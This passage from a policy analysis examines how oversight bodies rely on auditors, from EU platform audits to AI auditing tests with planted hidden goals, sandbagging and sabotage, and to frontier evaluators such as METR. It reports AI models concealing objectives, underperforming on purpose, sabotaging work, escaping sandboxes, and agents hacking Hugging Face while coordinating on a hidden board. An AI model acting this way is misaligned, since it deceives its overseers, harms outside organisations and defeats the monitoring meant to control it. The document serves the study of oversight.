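Nineteen companies published their first audits at the end of 2024. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) reviewed most of them and found unjustified gaps. Many auditors seemed reluctant to interpret the law or judge systemic risks, especially those from recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see. Some audits used benchmarks the platforms defined themselves.

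Chapman (2025) argues in *From Ambiguity to Accountability* that without clear standards, an audit's outcome depends on which firm does it and how that firm defines the key terms. Suppose the law requires a platform to explain the "main parameters" of its recommender system. One auditor might check that an explanation exists, and another might test whether the explanation matches the system's behavior. Both could report that the platform complies, and a reader comparing only their conclusions would think the auditors had done the same work.

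FTI Consulting's audit of X, formerly Twitter, was unusually critical. The report is in X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024). According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), FTI gave unfavourable opinions even on some obligations that the Commission was investigating at the time. X hired a different firm, BDO, for its next audit, which covered August 2024 to June 2025 (X, 2025).

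X may have changed auditors for other reasons, such as price, and the change does not show that BDO was lenient. But other auditors could see that a critical firm had lost a prominent client. The ten-year limit did not prevent this because it restricts how long a platform may keep an auditor, not how soon it may replace one. In DeAngelo's model, the fear of losing a client this way gives an auditor a reason to keep quiet.

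In the second year, auditors across the industry reported better results. KPMG (2026), itself an audit firm, counted the opinions.

| Auditor's opinion | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG describes this as a steady improvement in outcomes. Platforms may well have fixed some of the problems from the first round, but auditors may also have become more lenient, or companies may have replaced the stricter ones. Nobody independently measured the same duties in both years, so the figures are consistent with all of these explanations. The Gujarat regulator would have seen an equally reassuring pattern in its auditors' pollution readings before anyone checked them.

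The audits have had little visible effect on the Commission's enforcement. The Commission opened its investigation of X in December 2023, before the first audit report existed, and fined the company €120 million in December 2025. FTI's findings may have helped, but the DSA Observatory questions how seriously the Commission takes the audits. KPMG says the Commission's open investigations still limit the overall conclusions auditors can reach. The Commission may therefore be least likely to get an independent opinion when it suspects a violation, which is when one would be most useful.

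Researchers noticed these weaknesses because the Act requires platforms to publish their audits, so anyone can compare them. The Commission could define tests that every auditor must run, though a strict standard might encourage the checklist approach that followed the early American rules for financial audits. A simpler step would be to require a platform that dismisses a critical auditor to explain why, and to have someone the platform didn't choose repeat part of the next audit.

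### Aims, knowledge and what the inquiries can't settle

| Case | Evidence that aims diverged | Evidence that knowledge was missing | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing and the FAA | Strong, for some delegates and FAA managers | Strong, at the FAA | How much of the delegates' silence came from pressure |
| TÜV and PIP | Strong for PIP, weak for TÜV | Strong, at TÜV | Whether TÜV preferred not to look |
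| Local Law 144 | Some for employers, none for auditors | Strong, at the city department | Whether the bias audits were accurate |
| Digital Services Act | Suggestive, from X's change of auditor | Some, since auditors had no agreed standard | Whether platforms improved or auditors softened |

The evidence of missing knowledge is stronger overall than the evidence of diverging aims. This could mean ignorance is more common, but the investigators' methods probably explain part of the difference. An outsider can read the same documents as an agency and show that it missed 17 potential problems. Showing that an inspector kept quiet to please someone usually takes emails, interviews or a confidential staff survey, and only the Boeing investigators had all of these. The table might look different if investigators in the other three cases had also obtained 600,000 pages of internal records.

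An oversight body that wants to spot when its AI auditors' aims diverge from its own should therefore secure access to their internal records in advance. It could require auditors to keep drafts, test logs and correspondence with the developer for several years, and reserve the right to read them. This would be much less work than reading everything as it arrives, and auditors would know that someone might look later.

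The cases also differ in who lacked the knowledge. In the FAA and New York cases, the oversight body lacked it, so a better auditor wouldn't have helped unless someone in the agency could use its findings. In the PIP case, the auditor lacked it, and a more expert agency that relied on TÜV's certificate would also have been deceived. Hiring specialists for the agency is a good remedy for the first problem and a partial one for the second.

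These four cases are known because something went wrong or someone looked for problems, so they are a poor guide to how often delegation fails. The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years, and between 2010 and 2018, when manufacturers were doing a large share of it, US airlines had one passenger death. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure looked only at Boeing's delegates, so its findings don't show whether 39% is an unusually high share to report undue pressure.

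Studying only failures can also make a common condition look like a cause. Suppose 60% of agencies that delegate inspections are short of staff, and that this has no effect on whether the inspections fail. About 60% of the failures would still involve an agency short of staff, and many inquiries would mention the shortage. Staff shortages probably do matter, since the Boeing inquiries traced specific gaps in the FAA's knowledge to its engineers' lack of involvement. But estimating how much they matter would require comparing the four failures with agencies where nothing went wrong.

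This list omits failures that never became public. New York's failure came to light because a Comptroller had the power to check the department's work, and the weaknesses in the platform audits came to light because the law required companies to publish the audits. An arrangement with confidential reports, no outside reviewer and no visible accident could have worse problems than any of these four without anyone outside it finding out.

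## Tests of AI auditors against faults planted on purpose

In a planted-fault test, someone builds a model with a flaw, auditors who don't know about the flaw investigate the model, and a referee compares their findings with what the builder put in. The right answer is therefore known from the start, whereas the investigators in the Boeing, breast implant and New York cases could compare the inspectors' work only with what someone else found later.

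An oversight body can use the result of such a test without following the auditor's reasoning. If the builder trained a model to quietly favour Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and the auditor concludes that it does, the auditor is right. The test mostly measures whether an auditor can find a fault, not whether it would report one to the oversight body, because an auditor usually has nothing to gain by keeping quiet in a test.

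### What a fair test needs

Whoever plants a flaw in a model must confirm that it is there, because otherwise an auditor who finds nothing may be right. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 bad habits, such as inventing citations or flattering users, and trained each model not to admit to its habit. They then tested each model in 50 scenarios to confirm that it showed the habit more strongly than the ordinary model did.

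Some models in a test should have no planted fault, because an auditor that called every model dangerous would find every planted fault and still be useless. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that once someone has measured an auditor's performance, its audit reports should give its false-alarm rate as well as what it can detect.

The referee also needs a rule for what counts as finding a flaw. In a test from *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an automated auditor examined models derived from a model that withheld information from users who might harm animals. The auditor typically noticed that the models advocated animal welfare but missed the withholding. A lenient referee might count that as a success. Sheshadri and colleagues let their auditor submit ten guesses and counted a success if any was right. That is reasonable for comparing tools, but an agency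 that received ten suspicions, nine of them wrong, would still have to work out which one to act on.

### Human teams

Much of the later work builds on *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues published in March 2025. They trained a model to pursue a goal and conceal it. The goal was a form of reward hacking, in which a model seeks high scores in training instead of doing what its developers wanted. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams found the goal.

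This was encouraging, but the test had only four teams looking for one flaw, so it shows little about how often auditors would find other flaws. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that a team can't repeat the game once it knows the answer, and that recruiting enough expert auditors for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game run by the UK AI Security Institute. The builders made five models, two of which deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. The other three performed normally but could have harmless oddities, such as using too many double negatives. A team of three or four auditors had 160 person-hours to identify the underperforming models. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two that underperformed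 and wrongly flagging all three of the others. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

A game at Anthropic the following month went much better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two models without that training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of test conversations, and a researcher who had two hours to study the results classified all five models correctly.

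The agent's summary and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but lost this evidence when it combined thousands of results. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. An oversight body that sees only an auditor's summary could miss a serious fault in the same way.

Both games used five models, so either result could be partly luck, but the difficulty of the faults probably explains most of the difference. The British builders were trying to fool the auditors, while Anthropic's saboteurs didn't try to hide the faults. Anthropic was also testing its own audit, and the auditor was one of the study's authors. An oversight body can't interpret a score of three out of three without knowing how hard the faults were to find.

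### Automated auditors

AI agents can take the same test hundreds of times without remembering the answer, so researchers can measure their success rates more precisely. In Anthropic's tests on the model with the hidden goal, a single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Anthropic had developed the agents on the same model, so they might do worse on a new one. A different agent, which held a broad range of test conversations, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a human had to review the many transcripts it produced.

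In AuditBench, an agent that could only chat with the model found the planted habit in 35.5% of runs, and the best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. The average success rate across tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on how the builders had trained the model. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so an agent based on one of today's strongest models might do considerably better.

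These tests give mixed evidence on whether deeper access helps. Anthropic's agents needed tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data to do well on the hidden-goal model, and an evaluator with only an API would have neither. In AuditBench, tools for examining the internals did worse than the best tools that only fed the model text. Sheshadri and colleagues also offered agents a tool for having the model continue a piece of text, but in two thirds of the runs the agents never used it. An oversight body that negotiates deeper access for its auditor should probably check that the access helps the auditor find more faults.

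The highest detection rate comes from a test on much simpler systems. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, planted flaws in 24 models that predict stroke patients' outcomes and mixed them with eight clean models. Some flaws made a model underestimate the danger to a particular group of patients. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, audited each model three times by requesting predictions, and found the flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models.

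However, Liu and Yang, who knew what kinds of flaw to look for, wrote a short program that found all 24. Running a simple program like this is a good way to gauge how hard a test is. These medical models take 25 facts about a patient and return one number, so an auditor can search them far more thoroughly than is possible with a language model, which accepts any text.

### False alarms

GPT-6 Astra also reported many problems that Liu and Yang hadn't planted. They could check 1,089 of its reports with a program, and 60% failed the check. Most of the failed reports described real features of the model that were too small to count, but 15% of the 1,089 described something that wasn't in the model.

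False alarms can be much more common with language models. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, the automated auditor also examined an ordinary Llama model with no planted flaw. It concluded that the model had no hidden behaviour in only 8% of attempts when it worked from the model's answers to a direct question, and in about half of attempts with two other prompts. With the direct question, it typically reported a vague goal of keeping users engaged, which could describe almost any chatbot.

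When serious faults are rare, even a fairly low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose 10 of 200 models have a serious fault, and an auditor detects 90% of these faults but wrongly flags 10% of sound models. It would flag nine faulty models and 19 sound ones. If the agency delayed a release after every alarm, about two thirds of the delays would be mistakes.

### How many faults a test needs

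Suppose an oversight body wants to approve auditors that find 90% of faults and reject those that find only 60%. It sets the pass mark at 80% of the planted faults. If each fault is an independent trial, the auditors' chances of passing are as follows.

| Planted faults | Pass mark | Auditor that finds 90% | Auditor that finds 75% | Auditor that finds 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 93% | 53% | 17% |
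| 20 | 16 | 96% | 41% | 5% |
| 40 | 32 | 98% | 30% | under 1% |

With ten planted faults, one weak auditor in six would pass the test. With twenty faults, one weak auditor in twenty would pass, and a good auditor would fail only 4% of the time.

The same calculation works for false alarms. With 20 clean models and a limit of four false alarms, an auditor that wrongly flags 10% of clean models passes 96% of the time, and one that flags 40% passes 5% of the time.

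An auditor whose detection rate has drifted from 90% to 75% still has a 41% chance of passing a test with 20 faults (middle column). If it takes a new test each year, its chance of passing two in a row is about 17%. Annual tests would therefore probably reveal a moderate loss of skill within a couple of years, but one good result doesn't rule it out.

Similar faults provide less information than the independent faults assumed in the table. Liu and Yang's three audits of each model always agreed on whether there was a planted flaw, so their 72 audits provided little more evidence about detection than 24 would have. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 habits. Suppose a test's 20 faults are four versions each of five faults, and an auditor always finds all four versions or none. An auditor that finds 60% of faults would then have a 34% chance of passing, compared with 5% if the faults were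 independent.

A large test also takes a lot of work. The British auditors' first attempt took 32 person-hours per model. At that rate, testing 20 faulty models and 20 clean ones would take 1,280 person-hours, or about eight months' work for one person. Anthropic's researcher spent less than half an hour per model, but he was looking for sabotage that wasn't hidden. An oversight body could reduce the work by testing an auditor only on the dangers that the auditor will inspect for.

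### Credentials and proficiency tests

Checking an auditor's qualifications is much cheaper than testing the auditor against planted faults. In July 2025, the International Organization for Standardization and a partner body published ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), a standard for checking the qualifications of organisations that certify AI management systems, which are the policies and procedures companies use to run their AI work. The certificate therefore covers how a company manages AI, not whether a particular model is safe.

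*Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from NABCB, India's accreditation board for certification bodies, reproduces the standard's requirements. An auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, and four years of work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI. The auditor must also have completed 24 hours of training, and either ten days of auditing or three full audits in the past five years. Those audits can be of other management systems, such as ones for product quality. For up to two years after the year of publication, even an audit team leader can substitute experience of information security audits for experience of AI audits.

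The standard also addresses certifiers' motives by barring them from advising their clients on managing AI. If a client withholds confidential material the certifier needs, the certifier can't proceed with the audit until the client provides access.

These requirements are sensible, and in the supply-chain records auditors with more experience and audit training reported more violations. But none of the competence requirements in NABCB's checklist tests whether an auditor can find a fault that someone else already knows about. The closest one requires a competent evaluator to watch a new auditor at work. The evaluator can see whether the auditor asks good questions and follows the procedure, but can't tell that the auditor has missed a fault if the evaluator missed it too. Certifiers must also monitor auditors partly through feedback from clients or the market, and clients may prefer an auditor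 who finds little.

Laboratories use a different approach, called proficiency testing. An outside organiser sends the same sample, such as water with a known amount of lead, to many laboratories and compares their results with the correct value. A regulator can see if a laboratory reported half the true amount without understanding the chemistry.

An oversight body could similarly give the same set of doctored models to several AI auditors. If only one auditor misses a fault, that auditor probably has a weakness. If they all miss it, the fault may be unusually hard to find, or the auditors may share a blind spot, perhaps because their tools use the same underlying model. A doctored model takes skilled work to build and loses much of its value once auditors know which fault it contains, whereas water samples are cheap to prepare and laboratories can retake the test with a new one.

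Checking credentials can complement testing auditors on planted faults, because it is a cheap way to exclude people with no relevant background, so fewer auditors have to take the expensive test.

### When a good score misleads

Planted faults may differ from natural ones, and it isn't clear which are harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planting a narrow habit may change only a small, recognisable part of a model, so their models may be easier to audit than ones whose problems developed by accident. Taylor and colleagues think direct training may have made their models harder to catch. An auditor's score of 90% on planted faults is therefore a poor estimate of the share of natural faults it would find.

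The scores are more useful for comparing auditors, but even the ranking can depend on the choice of faults. In AuditBench, the agent with ordinary chat access detected the habit of withholding information to protect animals in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. When it could also read summaries from another auditing agent, it detected the animal habit in 37 runs and the deference in 41. The chat-only version would therefore rank higher in a test of the animal habit alone, but lower in a test of deference alone. An oversight body should choose faults that resemble the dangers it cares about most.

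Models without a planted flaw may also have real problems. In Anthropic's sabotage game, one of the two supposedly benign models gave a clearly false report when it was meant to be monitoring another system. An auditor that noticed this would have found a real problem that the builder didn't expect. The referee should therefore check unexpected findings before counting them as false alarms.

Building the tests requires expertise that the oversight body lacks. It could ask a government institute or a second evaluator to build them, and one set of models could test several auditors if they all took the test at about the same time. The builder should not depend on any of the developers the auditors inspect. Such a builder could be hard to find at present, since Anthropic's staff helped write the hidden-goal study, AuditBench, the sabotage study and even the British institute's paper. A licensing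 test would also need new models, because the AuditBench models are public and auditors can practise on them.

An auditor that knows it is being tested will probably try harder than usual. The oversight body could hide doctored models among the real ones, but the developer would normally have to help and might warn the auditor. Frontier inspections are also rare. If an evaluator does 20 a year and two involve doctored models, testing it on 20 faults would take ten years. Planting worrying transcripts among the thousands that an auditor reviews would be quicker, but this would test whether the auditor notices evidence and not whether it can produce any.

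An auditor can also pass an announced test and then keep quiet about a fault in a paying client's model. Hidden tests could help detect this, as long as the auditor believes it is inspecting the client's real model. An auditor that finds 90% of faults but reports only 40% of those it finds in a client's model would score about 90% on an announced test and 36% on a hidden one. The difference could also come from laziness, but the agency would at least know that the auditor could do much better.

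Without hidden tests, an agency could check an auditor against faults that other people discover independently. Suppose outside researchers find five serious faults in models the auditor has inspected, and the auditor reported only two of them, though it normally finds 90% of faults of that kind. An auditor performing as well as it did in testing would report two or fewer less than 1% of the time. Before suspecting the auditor of favouring the developer, the agency should check whether the auditor had as much time and access as it did in the test.

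## Evaluators of frontier AI developers and the bodies that rely on them

The planted-fault tests mostly measured research teams and automated tools. The organisations that inspect OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors work on models whose faults nobody knows in advance, and they can usually examine unreleased models only with the developer's permission. Most public information about this work comes from the evaluators' own reports, the developers' announcements and journalists' sources, some unnamed. This evidence shows fairly well who depends on whom, but rarely whether the dependence changed a finding.

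### Who inspects, who pays and who opens the door

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for models that secretly work against their developers' intentions. Irregular, a security company that used the name Pattern Labs until 2025, tests what models can do in cyberattacks. OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) name all three among the company's outside testers, along with the British and American government institutes.

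METR says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from frontier developers' employees. It received about $17 million through a group of philanthropists in 2024, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), and its *Updates* report commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR also receives money from two of the public bodies most likely to rely on its work. The UK AI Security Institute is among its funders, and the European AI Office pays it for technical advice.

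Developers don't pay METR fees that they could threaten to withhold, but they can stop inviting it to assess their models. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments since March 2023, and companies took part in 19 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. METR therefore depends on developers' cooperation for most of its risk assessments, although this dependence alone doesn't show that its goals have changed.

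Faculty has much closer commercial ties to Anthropic, the developer it will inspect. It belongs to the consulting company Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first "embedded" evaluator, meaning one that works inside the developer. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies already have a joint business group. A bad report could therefore put Accenture's joint business with Anthropic at risk, as well as its evaluation fee.

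A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Such a rule could help some of the group win work, but it also addresses a real conflict of interest. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic expects evaluators to be independent, for instance by owning no shares in the developer and taking no funding from it. Faculty would fail the second condition if Anthropic applied it to everyone. Faculty's work was still at an early stage in October 2026, so this case shows only a risk of goal divergence.

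Taxpayers fund the British and American institutes, but developers decide whether to cooperate with them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its agreements with both as voluntary. If a developer withdrew, the institute could still test its public models, but would lose early access and much of the information the developer's staff could provide.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

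In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to examine what the agents had done. The results appeared on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI published its own 37-page account the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

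METR took no payment for the investigation but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It could probably have paid for that use itself, since the amount was under 1% of the money it had recently raised. However, it could not have obtained the records of the attack from anyone other than OpenAI.

OpenAI set the dates that the investigation could cover. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in by agents at OpenAI itself, OpenAI's own investigation, and its plans to prevent another attack. An agency would therefore have learned little from the report about whether OpenAI had responded well, however carefully the three researchers worked.

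OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The researchers' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

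OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the researchers changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues explain that METR relies on good relationships with companies. They worried that the investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this worry "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

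This is the clearest sign of goal divergence in the public record of frontier evaluators, because the auditor disclosed it. An agency would presumably want the frankest possible account of the attack, whereas METR also wanted developers to allow the next investigation. That second aim may also serve the public. A slightly gentler report could be worthwhile if it led to three more investigations, but readers cannot tell how much gentler the report became. An agency could find out fairly easily by obtaining the private reports and comparing them with the published one.

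The report doesn't look like the work of a captured auditor. It describes about 1,200 agents exchanging messages on a hidden board, which was embarrassing for OpenAI. The researchers also pushed for better evidence. They started with two days on site and about 285 transcripts selected by OpenAI. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a broader set of almost 1,200 transcripts.

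There was too much material for the researchers to read, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. These assistants made mistakes that the researchers didn't catch for some time, and often accepted the attackers' view of events. The researchers couldn't rule out that their assistants had lied. Such an audit would get the lowest grade under Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme. That seems harsh, because the researchers checked passages by hand and disclosed the weakness. But the risk of error was serious, and the auditor's dependence on OpenAI's technology increased it.

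### Who controls publication

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that his company would do the same (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Amodei also wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence".

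The negotiations went less smoothly. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. By 8 October, Anthropic's position had apparently softened.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but new ones would need its approval to publish. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information but didn't seek approval over whole reports. These replies don't fully contradict the unnamed sources, because a developer can leave a conclusion alone and still remove the evidence for it.

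METR had already accepted a version of this arrangement. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it examined internal models and evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared but had no editorial control over the public report, according to METR's announcement, reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. If METR concluded that a developer's monitoring missed dangerous behaviour, and the developer removed the transcripts that showed this, METR could still publish its conclusion, but readers would have to take its word for it, and what Tirole's model calls hard evidence would have become soft.

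Evaluators can partly compensate by assessing a developer's redactions. In its *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), METR compared Anthropic's published risk report with the unredacted version and assessed the company's reasons for each kind of removal. METR didn't do this in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), although the report it reviewed relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published.

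The companies have some reason to worry about trade secrets, because an evaluator who works with several developers could carry one developer's methods to another, perhaps without meaning to. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which limits information to a small group inside METR. Even so, METR disclosed two security incidents in August, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case.

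One proposal in the talks was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would reduce leaks, but it could make an evaluator more dependent on a single company and would prevent testers from seeing how the same problem looks elsewhere. If developers want such a rule, applying it to individual testers would do less damage than applying it to a whole organisation. A columnist in Financial Express suggested that an independent security expert should decide what must stay out of public reports, which would at least take the decision away from the company with the most to hide.

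On 15 October, Anthropic announced terms for METR that came close to Amodei's proposal. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can remove information in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing what was removed.

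METR still has no access to customer data, legal advice or the design of the models. The restriction on design could matter, because a model's design may affect whether people can follow its reasoning. METR is also the only evaluator with these terms so far. Anthropic has three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish.

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. They put the best practice of early 2026 at the first level, where auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly examine a particular system. The second level requires deeper access and a view of the company as a whole. METR's arrangement with Anthropic looks closer to the second level, but it is too new to show what METR can do with it.

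Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors at the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. But bank inspectors work for the regulator, which can use their findings to order changes. METR reports to no public authority under these terms, and Anthropic let it in voluntarily. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of inspectors and that six people would struggle just to keep up with the documents.

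The dispute shows that developers' aims differ from those of a public that wants full reports, but not that the evaluators' aims have shifted toward the developers'. The evaluators apparently resisted some of the restrictions, and METR publicly asked developers for private interviews with staff and openness about redactions the day before Anthropic announced its terms.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

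Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He also wrote that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of its intellectual property.

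OpenAI, however, said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* by the AI commentator Zvi.

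Public evidence doesn't show which account is right. OpenAI hasn't described the violations in any detail, and the researchers have an interest in defending themselves. An agency with the power to demand records could read OpenAI's internal investigation and the messages it covered, but an agency without that power would have only the public evidence.

The dismissals could affect evaluators whichever account is true. An employee who saw OpenAI fire METR's main contact may say less to the next evaluator, especially if OpenAI hasn't clearly explained what conduct was unacceptable. The evaluator would then hear about fewer problems and write a milder report, even if its aims hadn't changed. This would look much like capture to an agency. So far it is only a risk, because nobody has measured whether OpenAI's staff have become less open.

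The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to cut ties with METR. That hasn't happened. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord. The main terms differ a lot between assessors, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

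| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions | Six people for four months, with staff OpenAI has approved | Two reports, after redaction of confidential information |
| METR | Look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training by reward | Records and versions of the model from that run | After redaction of confidential information |
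| Transluce | Examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, documents and researchers for six weeks | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internals during training | "Deep access", with few details | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

This is an improvement on the summer, when the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent a total of at most 18 person-days on OpenAI's premises. Apollo's team will have about 24 person-months.

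The assessors' access still falls well short of an employee's. None of them can read OpenAI's internal messages, and only two seem able to talk to employees, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would give an employee with a complaint about the company good reason not to contact them.

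Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. These protections are useful, and an agency could also use a run of refusals to decide what to investigate.

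OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to more employees. Korbak thought the company was quietly retreating from Altman's promise. The terms do offer less than Altman promised, though a first pilot may be smaller than what comes later.

METR now works with Anthropic and OpenAI on very different terms. Its employees have broad access to Anthropic's risk work, but at OpenAI they will start with one training run, which OpenAI acknowledges is narrower than METR proposed. METR's skill and reputation are the same in both places, so the difference must come mostly from what each developer would allow. An agency comparing METR's findings at the two companies should consider that a shorter list of problems at OpenAI could reflect a narrower search.

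Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to auditing, since its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. Zvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal suggests some independence, but a possible sale would still give Goodfire a strong reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. An oversight body shouldn't count Goodfire's findings as an external audit just because they appear in the same announcement.

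None of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This may be what an agency most wants to know, but no evaluator was asked to find out, so the gap doesn't come from an evaluator drifting from its assignment. Courts may answer part of the question. California sued OpenAI the same week over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, and a court can order a company to hand over records it would never show an assessor.

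### When the test itself goes wrong

Some of the 2026 failures came from mistakes in testing, with no sign that anyone wanted a particular result. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute began a routine cyber test on 25 July. During the test, models from OpenAI and another developer sometimes went beyond what was allowed. The institute told OpenAI about this on 3 August.

In other tests, Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from environments that should have had no connection to it, and then got into the systems of real organisations. METR had started investigating those incidents by October. For an agency that relies on such tests, this kind of error is worse than a wrong score because the testing itself harmed people outside it.

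The benchmark behind the Hugging Face attack also had a flaw. Its builders estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken in the way the instructions require. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task without knowing it. Better tasks might have made the attack less likely, though OpenAI was still responsible for keeping its agents contained.

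Blame is hard to assign when one organisation builds the test environment and another supplies the model. If a model escapes from an environment built by a security company such as Irregular, the developer can blame the faulty environment, the security company can blame the model's behaviour, and both may be right. OpenAI has called for developers, government institutes and independent evaluators to agree on common practices, including clearer rules about who must tell whom when something goes wrong.

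An oversight body would have needed no knowledge of hacking to ask beforehand who had checked that the environment had no internet connection, whether anyone had confirmed that each task was possible, and who had the authority to stop the test. An evaluator that couldn't answer would have revealed a weakness before any model ran. The answers would have revealed little about the evaluator's motives, but motives don't seem to have been the problem in these cases.

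### New remits for the government institutes

The aims of the public bodies have also changed. Britain's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2023, and its first plans included tests for misuse, effects on society and loss of control. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus.

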